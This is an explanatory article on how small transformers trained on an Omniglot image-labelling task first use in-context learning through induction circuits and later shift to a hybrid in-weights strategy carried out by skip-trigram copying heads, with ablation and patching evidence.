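# How in-context and in-weights strategies share and exchange circuits during transformer training

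## In-context and in-weights strategies, and the attention circuits behind them

Today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or in some experiments images) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, until those probabilities fit the training data. The weights are then fixed, and the network's response to a new input depends on both the weights and the input. For many tasks, either could supply the answer. Since 2023, several groups have found that small transformers trained on such tasks often take the answer from the input at first and, after much more training, take it largely from the weights. Work on this change is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reconstruct a trained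 network's computation from its internal parts.

In one labelling task, each sequence shows a drawing of a handwritten character followed by a number, a drawing of a different character followed by another number, and then a new drawing of one of the two characters. The network has to output the number that goes with this last drawing, called the query. For example, if the first character is followed by 17, the second by 42, and the query shows the first character, the correct output is 17. In this example, the first character also goes with 17 in every training sequence.

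The network can arrive at 17 in two ways. It can find the earlier drawing of the same character in the sequence and copy the number beside it, which works for any character and any number, including pairs that never occurred in training. This is an in-context strategy (ICL, for in-context learning), because it solves the task with information found in the current input, without any change to the weights. An in-weights strategy (IWL, for in-weights learning) instead relies on associations that training has stored in the weights. Here, that association is the link between this character and 17, so the network needs only the last drawing.

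Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the term ICL more broadly, measuring it in language models as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, whatever caused the drop. Experiments on small transformers mostly use the narrower sense of the labelling example. Even in that sense, the border between in-context and in-weights strategies is not sharp. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, caution that ICL can depend partly on stored information, and that apparent remembering can involve copying from the input. In the best-studied labelling task, the strategy that outlasts ICL is a hybrid of the two.

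### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but what an early layer adds to it stays available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's contribution as

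$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the vectors of all positions after layer $\ell$. The MLP, or feed-forward block, transforms each position separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another. Many of the experiments on ICL and IWL leave out the feed-forward blocks, which makes the network much easier to analyse and still lets it solve the task.

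An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, and the products are that position's query, key and value. To find the output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

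$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. When one weight $A_{ij}$ is large, the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$, and its output is close to a copy of what the value matrix extracted at $j$.

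Queries and keys determine where an attention head gets its information, while values and the output matrix determine what it moves and how that affects the prediction. Elhage and colleagues show that these two parts, matching and copying, are separate. Researchers can study copying by itself by recording the attention weights in one run of the network, then holding them at those values in a second run. Two strategies can therefore, in principle, have the same copying part and differ only in how they match.

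Heads in a second layer read a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a later head can use that output. In K-composition, it enters the head's keys and changes what each earlier position can be matched on. In Q-composition, it enters the queries and changes what the current position matches with. In V-composition, it enters the values and changes what the head moves from the positions it attends to. Without composition, a second layer would only add more heads of the kind a one-layer network already has. In a two-layer, attention-only language model they analyzed, most heads showed negligible composition. The exception was K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads, which together formed an induction circuit.

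### The induction circuit

A circuit is a set of model parts, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, that together carry out one identifiable computation. The induction circuit completes a repeated pattern. When a sequence contains A, then B, and later A again, the circuit raises the predicted probability that B comes next.

To predict B at the end of a sequence A B … A, an induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at B's position then encodes both B and the fact that A came before it. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final A encodes A. Its keys draw on the previous-token head's output, so the key at each position encodes the preceding token. The query therefore matches the key at B's position, not the key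 at the first A. The head attends to B, and its value and output matrices pass B's identity on to the prediction.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A have no information in common at the start. The circuit needs two layers because a single head cannot connect them until an earlier head has copied some information about the first A onto B.

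In the labelling task, A is a drawing and B is its number. The previous-token head adds a description of each drawing to the number that follows it, and the induction head finds the number whose description matches the query drawing and copies it. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports this arrangement in a trained two-layer network, where first-layer attention merges each item with its label and second-layer attention picks out the merged pair that matches the query. Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified network whose whole course of training they could describe with 19 numbers. Only three of these grew large. One made each label attend to the item before it, one made the query attend to the label whose item matched, and one sent that label to the output. When they let only those three change, the network learned almost exactly as before, if anything slightly faster. Every sequence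 had new random items and labels, so there was nothing to memorize. The result therefore shows that an induction circuit can form by itself when it is the only solution, but not how it forms when IWL is also available.

Two drawings of the same character are never identical, so the match between them has to be approximate. Olsson and colleagues propose that similar circuits in language models complete patterns in which the earlier pair only resembles the current one, and that these circuits account for most ICL in large models. They formally define an induction head more narrowly, by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to. Random tokens make a good test because knowing common word sequences doesn't help predict them.

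### The skip-trigram copier

A single attention layer can also copy, though more crudely. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads of one-layer models in terms of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B together make C more likely. The head attends from B to A because its weights store an association between them, and its output then favours C, which is very often A again. By one summary measure of the weights, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model they examined were mainly copying heads. They call this a very primitive form of ICL, because the head copies a token from the input but only to places where stored statistics make that token plausible.

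In the labelling task, a skip-trigram copier attends from the query to one particular label, wherever it appears in the context, and copies it to the output. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, write the pattern as "[label] … [query] → [label]". If a character is always labelled 17, the query vector computed from its drawing matches the key of the token 17 itself, regardless of which drawing is next to that 17.

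Both circuits end with a head that attends from the query to a label earlier in the sequence and copies it. An induction head finds the label by matching the query to the item before it, which requires no stored character-label pairings. A skip-trigram copier matches the query directly to the label, so its weights must already contain the pairing. If the two numbers in the example are swapped, so that the first character stands next to 42 and the second next to 17, and the query is the first character, the induction circuit outputs 42 and the skip-trigram copier still outputs 17.

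An in-weights strategy can also work without copying. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows a two-layer network with one head per layer as it learns to predict the second token of a pair that occurred earlier in its input. Learning concentrated on four directions in weight space. Three of them together formed an in-context solution, the only one that works for the rare part of the data. The fourth mapped each token directly to its usual partner through a stored table of associations. Unlike a skip-trigram copier, such a table can produce the partner even when it doesn't appear in the input.

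### How researchers test a claim about a circuit

Attention weights show where a head attends, but not whether the network's answer depends on that attention. To test this, researchers intervene on the network and see what changes.

Ablation tests whether a part of a model is necessary. It removes the part, usually by replacing its output with zeros or an average, and measures how much performance falls. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models, ICL dropped sharply. Their full analysis covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations. To separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through composition, researchers can remove its output while holding the attention weights, or the keys or values, of later heads at their recorded values. Ablation can understate a head's importance, since a second head may do the same job and hide the loss.

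Clamping attention tests whether a head copies what it attends to, separately from what determines its attention. The experimenter sets the attention weights by hand, for example by splitting attention in a chosen ratio between the correct label and the wrong one, and checks whether the output follows. If it does, the head copies whatever it attends to, and the remaining question is what determines where it attends.

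Patching uses two inputs. One runs the network on both, takes the activations of some part (its internal values for that input) from one run, and inserts them into the other. Suppose a score $M$ measures the behaviour, the receiving input is $x_1$ and the donor input is $x_2$. Barez and colleagues give the recovered share of the difference as

$$\frac{M(x_1 \text{ with the part from } x_2) - M(x_1)}{M(x_2) - M(x_1)} .$$

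A value near 1 means the patched part carries most of what distinguishes the two cases, and a value near 0 means it carries little. The ratio is unstable when the two inputs score almost the same, and it can fall below 0 or above 1.

A weight transplant replaces part of a network's weights, for every input, with the same part from another point in training or from another run. It suits questions about change over time. If the second layer of the fully trained network works just as well inside the network from much earlier in training, then whatever changed the network's behaviour in between happened outside that layer. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues rely heavily on this test.

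Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence that induction heads account for most ICL as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models.

### The finding that in-context learning can fade

Until 2023, most research assumed that ICL was permanent once it appeared. Singh, Chan and colleagues tested this assumption on a larger version of the labelling task, with 1,600 classes of handwritten characters and 20 drawings of each. Each input contained eight drawing-and-label pairs followed by a query. Three of the eight pairs came from the query's class, and the labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a model could solve every training sequence with either strategy.

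To see whether the network used ICL or IWL, Singh, Chan and colleagues tested it on altered sequences. For ICL, they took drawings from two classes and gave each class the label 0 or 1 at random, so that only the pairs in the context could reveal the answer and guessing would score 50%. For IWL, they kept the training labels but removed every drawing of the query's class from the context. An earlier study by Chan and colleagues in 2022 had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 training steps, while ICL was still rising. Singh, Chan and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. Accuracy on the ICL test peaked and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly rose. The training loss, the error that training reduces, kept falling and so gave no sign of the decline in ICL. That decline is surprising because every training sequence contained the pair that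 ICL needed to find the answer.

They saw the same rise and fall in networks of different depths, with different numbers of classes, and with items built from the token embeddings of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, instead of drawings. They name the lack of experiments on full language models as their main limitation. Later work studies the pattern in other small settings. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), which studies classification from examples in the input, treats it as established that ICL comes first and gradually gives way to IWL. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* examines the pattern in sequences from mixtures of Markov chains, where each state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the previous state.

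The first proposed explanation for the loss of ICL was that ICL and IWL circuits compete for room in the residual stream. A wider stream should reduce that competition, and wider networks did keep ICL for longer. Because width might simply have made ICL easier, Singh, Chan and colleagues also trained networks on data that only ICL could solve. Extra width brought no consistent gain there, which favours the competition explanation. They conjectured that IWL eventually wins because softmax attention never puts all its weight on the matching item, so a solution that depends on matching keeps a small error that training can still reduce by storing the labels.

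It is unclear what replaces ICL. Pure IWL seems doubtful, because accuracy on the IWL test rose very slowly even though the network labelled its training sequences perfectly. Singh, Chan and colleagues attributed the low scores to how much the test sequences differed from the training data, but they also found preliminary signs that the network still used its input to narrow down the possible labels. It is harder to explain why ICL appears at all if training later replaces it. Competition can explain why one circuit replaces another, but not why the losing circuit forms first. The only explanations suggested in the 2023 work were quirks of the optimisation method and random starting weights that happened to favour ICL.

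## A small image-labelling task that shows one strategy replacing the other

The 2023 experiments did not show what replaces ICL, and a 12-layer network with feed-forward blocks has so many parts that the answer is hard to find. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for a smaller network that still gains ICL and then loses it. They found that two attention layers without feed-forward blocks were enough, on a version of the labelling task with two pairs in the context instead of eight.

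### The network and its training data

Each layer has eight attention heads. Each position in the sequence has a 64-dimensional vector, and each head uses 8-dimensional queries, keys and values. Attention alone ignores token order, so the network uses learned absolute position embeddings. It learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's own vector.

The drawings come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Flips and rotations turn these into 12,984 classes, and the transformer trains on a random 12,800 of them, or 256,000 drawings. Each class keeps its own label throughout training. An image-recognition network already trained on photographs converts each drawing into a vector for the transformer.

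A training sequence has five tokens: a drawing, its label, a second drawing, its label, and the query drawing. The network assigns a probability to every label, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. One of the two drawing-label pairs always comes from the query's class. Data with this property are called bursty, by analogy with text, where a rare word tends to appear several times in one document and not at all in most others.

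Every sequence in this task is bursty, so ICL's fading cannot be explained by training sequences that lack a matching pair. Singh, Chan and colleagues point out that ICL had already faded in the 2022 study when some training sequences lacked such a pair. That was expected, because ICL cannot solve those sequences and the network has to store the labels to get them right.

Training uses the Adam optimiser (decay constants 0.9 and 0.999) with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 32 sequences per step. The code is public. These details come from the March 2025 preprint. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July with the same title and abstract, and their talk slides report the same hybrid outcome.

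### Four altered sequences that separate the strategies

Every strategy gives the same answer on a training sequence, so we cannot distinguish them by training accuracy. An evaluator is a set of altered test sequences on which the strategies give different answers. Suppose the training labels are always 17 for character A, 42 for B, 58 for C and 90 for D. In each row below, the query is a drawing of A.

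| Sequence type | Context | Counted as correct | ICL answers | CIWL answers | Pure IWL answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A 17, B 42 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| ICL evaluator | A 0, B 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, a guess | 17, not an option | 50% |
| IWL evaluator | C 58, D 90 | 17 | 58 or 90 | 58 or 90 | 17 | 0.008% |
| CIWL evaluator | C 17, D 90 | 17 | 17 or 90, a guess | 17 | 17 | 50% |
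| Flip evaluator | A 42, B 17 | 42 | 42 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) is the hybrid strategy, in which the model stores the item-to-label mapping in its weights but produces the label only if it appears in the input.

The ICL and IWL evaluators follow the two 2023 tests. The IWL sequence contains neither the number 17 nor another drawing of A, so the network has to recall the label from its weights. The CIWL evaluator puts 17 back, but next to a randomly chosen wrong character. A network that uses only ICL finds no drawing that matches the query and has to guess. A network that uses only IWL would also pass the CIWL evaluator, so the evidence for the hybrid is a high score on that evaluator together with a score near chance on the IWL evaluator.

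All the 50% chance levels depend on how accuracy is scored. For every evaluator except IWL, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues check which of the two labels in the context the network rates higher, and ignore the other 12,798. They call the result in-context accuracy. If all the labels counted, a random guess would be right once in 12,800 tries, and accuracy would jump to about 50% once the network learned to repeat either label from the context, even if it could not pick the correct one. Scoring over two labels removes that jump and gives the curves a common baseline. Two-label scoring would be meaningless for the IWL evaluator, because the correct label is not in the context, so its accuracy is measured over all 12,800.

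Two-label scoring can also overstate what a network has learned. A stored preference for 17 over a random label would raise the CIWL score above 50% without any use of the context, even if that preference were much too weak to make the network output 17. High in-context accuracy on the CIWL evaluator is therefore more convincing when accuracy over all labels is also high.

### Why the Flip evaluator measures dominance

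A high score on the ICL evaluator shows that the network has a working ICL circuit, but not that the network relies on that circuit when a stored answer is also available, because the evaluator's sequences have no stored answer. The CIWL evaluator has a similar limitation, since its context contains no matching drawing.

Suppose that a network's ICL circuit adds 2 points to the score of the label beside the matching drawing, and its CIWL circuit adds 3 points to the label stored for the query's class. Only the first circuit adds points on the ICL evaluator, and only the second does on the CIWL evaluator, so the network answers correctly on both. Both scores are near 100%, and neither shows which circuit is stronger. On a Flip sequence, 42 gets 2 points and 17 gets 3, so the network outputs 17. Flip accuracy of 100% means that the network follows ICL whenever the two circuits disagree, and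 0% means that it outputs the stored label.

The ICL circuit may still exist when the Flip score is 0%, because that score shows only that the in-weights strategy overrides it. We can conclude that the circuit has gone only if the score on the ICL evaluator also falls to chance. A Flip score of 50% can mean that the two strategies are evenly matched or that the network is untrained and guessing. The other two evaluators distinguish these cases.

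### The time course of the switch

The network starts at chance on everything. Its second-layer circuits then form, and the ICL and Flip scores climb. ICL and CIWL are both present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences (roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000, at 32 sequences per step), and the balance shifts steadily from ICL to CIWL. The Flip score peaks early in this period, when ICL determines the output. It then falls through 50%, where the two strategies are about equally strong, and ends at 0%, by which time accuracy on the CIWL evaluator has risen to almost 100%.

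The amount of training per class helps explain this timing. With 12,800 classes, each has been the query about 230 times on average after 3 million sequences, and about 1,560 times after 20 million. Every sequence, whatever its characters, trains the same operation of matching two drawings and copying a label, while the stored pairing between A and 17 is trained only when A comes up. So it is plausible that a general matching circuit develops first and that the 12,800 separate pairings take longer.

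Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also continued the run for 16 times as long, to around 300 million sequences, and scored it over all 12,800 labels. CIWL accuracy still saturated, so the network was producing the stored label and not just rating it above one alternative. Accuracy on the IWL evaluator ended at 0.08%, which is ten times chance but which they say could be noise. This explains the 2023 result in which networks labelled their training sequences perfectly but did badly on the IWL test. The labels were in the weights, but the network could give the right one only if it appeared in the input. We cannot tell from the behavioural scores how two attention layers do this.

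### When the effect appears

ICL rose and fell in a curve of the same shape in all six runs, which started from three random initialisations. Changing the order of the data made little or no difference, and changing the initial weights shifted only the timing. This is some evidence against the 2023 suggestion that ICL appears because the starting weights happen to favour it.

The effect depends on how the network represents position. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tried two alternatives to learned embeddings: sinusoidal embeddings, which add a fixed wave pattern to each position, and rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. With either, the two-layer network never acquired ICL. They suspect that these schemes make it hard for the first layer to learn previous-token heads, but they did not test this. Larger networks do not have this problem, and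 the 12-layer networks of 2023 gained ICL with sinusoidal embeddings. So the need for learned embeddings seems to come from the network's small size, not from ICL itself.

The number of classes and the number of drawings per class matter more. In the two-layer network, ICL dominated for a time only when there were many classes. With 1,600 classes of 20 drawings, ICL still rose and fell, but to a smaller extent. With 1,600 classes of 5 drawings, ICL never emerged, and pure IWL grew somewhat stronger late in training. The proposed explanation is that CIWL forms too quickly for ICL to emerge when there is so little to store.

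Singh, Chan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with larger networks in 2023 by varying the number of classes and the number of drawings per class while keeping the total at 256,000 drawings. With 12,800 classes of 20 drawings, ICL reached a higher peak and declined more gently than with 1,600 classes of 160. Increasing the drawings per class from 10 to 15 to 20 raised the peak but made the decline steeper, while 160 lowered the peak. The researchers tentatively suggest that having many classes helps because each class then appears less often. Consistent with this, the ICL peak came much later when class frequencies followed a moderate power law, with a few common classes and many rare ones. Under an extreme power law, in which a handful of classes made up most of the data, the network never developed ICL.

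Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, found the same fading on Omniglot when the labels stayed stable across training. Like the Flip evaluator, their measure uses inputs on which the context and the trained associations lead to different answers, and it runs from 1 (pure reliance on context) to 0 (pure reliance on weights). When Ku and colleagues drastically cut the vocabulary size, the order reversed, and the network adopted IWL first. They explain that a transformer first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn, even if another is better in the long run, and that a small vocabulary makes the associations easy to learn. IWL also came before ICL in a second task, predicting points on a sine curve, so ICL does not always come before an in-weights strategy, even in small tasks.

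### What the feed-forward blocks do to claims about the end of training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call CIWL the asymptotic strategy, meaning the one the network settles on if training continues long enough. This claim extrapolates from a finite training run. Such extrapolation has already misled researchers once, when the 2022 experiments stopped while ICL was still rising.

For the two-layer attention-only network, the extrapolation looks reasonable. The switch is over by about 20 million sequences, and nothing reverses it in the following 280 million. The extrapolation is less certain for networks with feed-forward blocks, which nearly all practical transformers have. With 12,800 classes of 20 drawings, adding these blocks changed little. With 12,800 classes of 5 drawings, ICL faded and then came back, which it had not done without the feed-forward blocks. Anyone who had stopped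 that run at the low point would have wrongly concluded that ICL was gone. With 1,600 classes of 5 drawings, the feed-forward blocks led to much more pure IWL, perhaps because these blocks are well suited to storing associations. The hybrid character of the final strategy may therefore depend on leaving them out.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues could not say with confidence where small networks with feed-forward blocks end up, and they confined their main analysis to attention-only ones. The claim about permanence therefore applies only to a kind of network that hardly anyone uses in practice. Their 12-layer runs with feed-forward blocks don't resolve the question either, because ICL faded much more slowly than in the small network and had not faded completely when the runs ended, after about 400 million sequences of ordinary bursty data.

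## The hybrid strategy that remains at the end of training

Once ICL has faded, the two-layer network outputs the stored label when that label appears in the context and almost never otherwise. Pure recall would not require the label to be in the context, so some part of the network must combine the stored pairing with the context labels. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues traced this to the second attention layer, where every head is a skip-trigram copier that finds the stored label in the context and copies it to the output.

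### Finding the stored label

The evidence for the first step comes from attention weights at the end of training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues recorded how much each second-layer head attends from the query to each earlier token in CIWL sequences, where the context contains nothing that an induction head could match to the query. When the context was C 17, D 90 and the query was a drawing of A, all eight heads put most of their attention on 17, about 0.8 on average. This held whether 17 was the second token or the fourth, so the heads were not attending to a fixed position.

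The heads behaved the same way on training sequences and on Flip sequences. The Flip result is more telling because the context contains a drawing of A next to the wrong label, 42, and the heads still attended to 17.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's queries and keys score pairs of attending and attended tokens, while its values and output matrix score pairs of attended and output tokens. Because nothing in the head scores all three tokens together, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay". Copying avoids this limitation of skip-trigrams because the output token is always the attended token. One copying operation can serve all 12,800 labels, and only the matching between queries and keys has to differ from one character to the next.

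### Copying it to the output

To test the second step, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues clamped the attention of one head at a time. They gave a fraction $w$ of its attention to the correct label and the remaining $1-w$ to the wrong one, then passed that head's output, without the other second-layer heads, through the rest of the network. The head's output is then

$$\mathrm{out} = W_O\big(w\, v_{\text{correct}} + (1-w)\, v_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

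If the head copies both labels equally strongly, the correct label's lead over the wrong one is proportional to $w-(1-w) = 2w-1$, which is positive when more than half of the attention is on the correct label. Over 5,000 CIWL sequences, the network's predictions followed the clamped attention almost perfectly for every head.

First-layer heads might do some of this copying too, since their output also reaches the final prediction through the residual stream. To check, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used a procedure from their earlier paper, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). It sets the output of every first-layer head to zero while holding the second layer's attention weights and values at those recorded in an ordinary run. This keeps the second layer's contribution unchanged and removes only what the first-layer heads send straight to the output.

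The procedure preserves the values as well as the attention weights. This matters because, as Olsson and colleagues note, preserving only the attention weights in an attention-only model is equivalent to subtracting every term that contains the removed head. Those terms include the head's effect on the second layer's values.

Removing the direct path lowered accuracy on the CIWL evaluator from 98.7% to 98.5%, so the second layer does essentially all the copying by the end of training. This is not necessarily true earlier in training. In the 2024 study, which used data that only ICL could solve, the same removal lowered the finished network's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, but first-layer heads had contributed directly earlier on, perhaps as skip-trigram copiers.

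### What the second layer needs from the first

Removing the first layer greatly reduces accuracy when the recorded weights and values are not used, so the second layer must compose with the first through its queries, keys or values. To find out which, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues again set the first layer's output to zero, but let one of the three change while keeping the other two at their recorded values.

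| What the second layer computes without the first layer's output | Accuracy on the CIWL evaluator | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (only the direct path is missing) | 98.5% | under 1% |
| Queries | 95.4% | 7% |
| Values | 59.3% | 81% |
| Keys | 57.5% | 85% |

The last column treats 98.7% as full performance and 50% as chance. The losses for keys and values add up to more than 100% because the circuit needs both. A head has to find the correct label before copying it, so breaking either step is nearly as bad as breaking both.

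At the position of label 17, the second layer reads a vector that contains the embedding of 17 plus whatever the first-layer heads added. If we remove that addition from the keys, the query drawing no longer matches 17 reliably. If we remove it from the values, the second-layer heads attend to the right place, but what they copy barely favours the right label. The queries hardly change when we remove the first-layer output, which suggests that the second layer reads the query drawing mostly from its original embedding.

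The size of the effect through values is unusual. Elhage and colleagues found that composition through values plays little part in small two-layer language models. They describe two heads composed this way as a single "virtual" head, because moving information twice is still just moving information. In the labelling network, the first-layer heads at label positions end up attending mostly to the label itself, so they move very little between positions and mainly rewrite the label's vector in place before the second layer reads it.

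It is less clear what the rewriting achieves. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that it turns each label into a prototype of its class, so that the vector at 17 resembles a typical drawing of A and the query can match it as it would another drawing. They say this is hard to verify directly. One obstacle is that the residual stream has no natural coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that we could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the network's behaviour. We therefore can't expect individual numbers in the vector at 17 to stand for features of A.

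### A one-layer network learns the same strategy

Large losses under ablation show that this trained network depends on its first layer, but not that the task requires one. Setting the first layer's output to zero gives the second layer inputs unlike any it received during training, so the network can fail even if different weights would have solved the task without a first layer.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same bursty data and found that it learned CIWL just as well. ICL never appeared, as we would expect, since an induction head needs two layers. All the heads attended from the query to the stored label in either position, and clamping showed that they all copied what they attended to.

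The one-layer result makes sense if the label embeddings can replace the missing layer. Each label enters the network as its own learned vector of 64 numbers. Training can adjust the vector for 17 until its key matches the queries from drawings of A, so no earlier head has to rewrite it. But the two-layer network's label embeddings are the same size and could have done the same, so it is puzzling that its second layer came to depend so heavily on the first.

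The dependence may come from ICL, since induction circuits also use composition through keys and values, and the two-layer network had an induction circuit before CIWL took over. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether CIWL can develop in a two-layer network without ICL. They prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, which blocks the induction circuit. ICL did not emerge, but CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule as before, so it doesn't need ICL to form first. When ICL does form first, it could still affect how the network implements CIWL. Testing that would require running the composition ablations on the network in which ICL never formed.

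### The small contribution of pure recall

The network could also store some pairings without using the context. It scored 0.08% on the IWL evaluator, above the chance level of 0.008%, so this remained possible, and Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the path that pure recall would use.

The direct path, as Elhage and colleagues call it, runs from the embedding of the query drawing to the output scores without passing through any attention head. Because it moves no information between positions, it can only relate the current token to the next one. In a language model, it helps predict "Obama" after "Barack". Here it could relate a drawing of A to label 17.

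When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues removed all the attention heads and left only this path, in-context accuracy on CIWL sequences was 62.46%, compared with 98.74% for the intact network. Without heads, the network cannot use the context, so 62.46% is the probability that it scores the correct label above one randomly chosen alternative. Chance would be 50%, so the network has stored some information about which label goes with which drawing.

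But a 62% success rate against one alternative is far too low for recall. On average, about 4,800 of the other 12,799 labels score higher than the correct one, so a network with only this path would almost never output the correct label when choosing among all the labels. This fits the score of 0.08%, although the attention heads probably also lower that score, since they copy the wrong labels from the context on an IWL sequence.

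Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also did the opposite ablation, removing the direct path while preserving everything the attention heads did. Accuracy fell only from 98.74% to 96.72%. They conclude that the direct path is auxiliary and that pure IWL contributes negligibly compared with ICL and CIWL.

Deeper networks may store more in their weights. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained 4-layer and 12-layer transformers on Omniglot sequences. Each sequence had eight drawing-label pairs, the labels were fixed, and the query's class always appeared in the context. Averaged over four runs, accuracy on sequences like those of the IWL evaluator improved as ICL gradually declined.

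The same study compared the 12-layer network with one that started with 4 layers and reached 12 by copying layers during training. The grown network retained more ICL and ended with lower IWL accuracy than the ordinary 12-layer network, and its scores on both tests were similar to those of the 4-layer network. This suggests that pure recall increases with the number of layers that train separately from the start. The two-layer network may therefore show almost no pure recall because it is small, and perhaps also because it lacks feed-forward blocks. Kapl and colleagues did not use a CIWL evaluator, so their experiments do not show how much of the deeper networks' success on training sequences came from recall and how much from the hybrid.

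### How eight heads could hold 12,800 associations

Another question is where the two-layer network stores its 12,800 pairings. Its eight second-layer heads have about 16,000 weights in total, excluding any bias terms, or little more than one per pairing. The label embeddings add 64 numbers per label, but the labels share a 64-dimensional space, and each head compares queries and keys in only eight dimensions. At most 64 directions in the 64-dimensional space can be perpendicular to one another, so most labels can't have a direction free of interference from other labels.

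Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that the heads store the associations in superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes the superposition hypothesis as the assumption that a neuron relates to several underlying features whose directions are not perpendicular. This lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with each other somewhat. The interference is low when only a few features matter at a time. The labelling task has 12,800 associations, but each sequence requires comparing only two.

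The network chooses the correct label over one alternative in 98.7% of CIWL sequences. If it made errors at the same rate against every other label, about 170 of the 12,799 alternatives would beat the correct one. Associations with this much interference are good enough for choosing between two labels in the context but nearly useless for recalling the correct label from all 12,800. This may partly explain why such a small network ends up with CIWL rather than pure IWL.

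Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues offer evidence for superposition, including two observations that suggest the heads share the work. The heads all look alike on average, but on individual sequences two heads can divide their attention between the two labels very differently. No head learns to attend only to the correct label, and the average weight on that label levels off around 0.8.

The third observation comes from changing the attention temperature. Dividing the attention scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax controls how sharply the head chooses between tokens. For these experiments, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues allowed the heads to attend only to the two labels. If the correct label's score is higher by $\Delta$, its weight is

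$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}} .$$

A lower temperature pushes the weight towards 0 or 1, depending on which label has the higher score. With $\Delta = 1.39$ and $T = 1$, the weight is 0.8. Halving the temperature raises it to 0.94.

Lowering the temperature of any second-layer head improved the network's performance when that head was the only one active. Larger scores would have had the same effect, so it is odd that training did not produce them. The reason seems to be how the heads interact. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues lowered one head's temperature with all eight heads active, performance often got worse.

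An invented example with two heads shows how this can happen. On one sequence, the first head gives the correct label a weight of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3. As in the clamping experiment, a head with weight $w$ on the correct label contributes $2w-1$ to that label's lead. The first head contributes $+0.6$ and the second $-0.4$, so the correct label leads by 0.2. If we halve the second head's temperature, its weight on the correct label falls to about 0.16 and its contribution to $-0.69$, so the wrong label now leads. On most other sequences, the second head favours the correct label, so sharpening it would strengthen a correct answer. Sharpening therefore improves the head by itself but can make the combination worse, because the softer attention let the other head correct its mistakes.

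The induction heads behaved differently in Singh and colleagues (2024), who trained a network with the same number of layers and heads, but on 50 characters with one drawing each and five possible labels, which they reassigned at random in every sequence. The strongest induction head achieved 98% accuracy without the other second-layer heads, those heads together achieved about 98% without it, and the heads' contributions were additive. The network had no character-label pairings to store, and one general matching operation worked for every character, so each head could learn the whole task. When the researchers trained the network from scratch with any one second-layer head active and the others disabled, it still reached near-perfect accuracy, though it learned more slowly.

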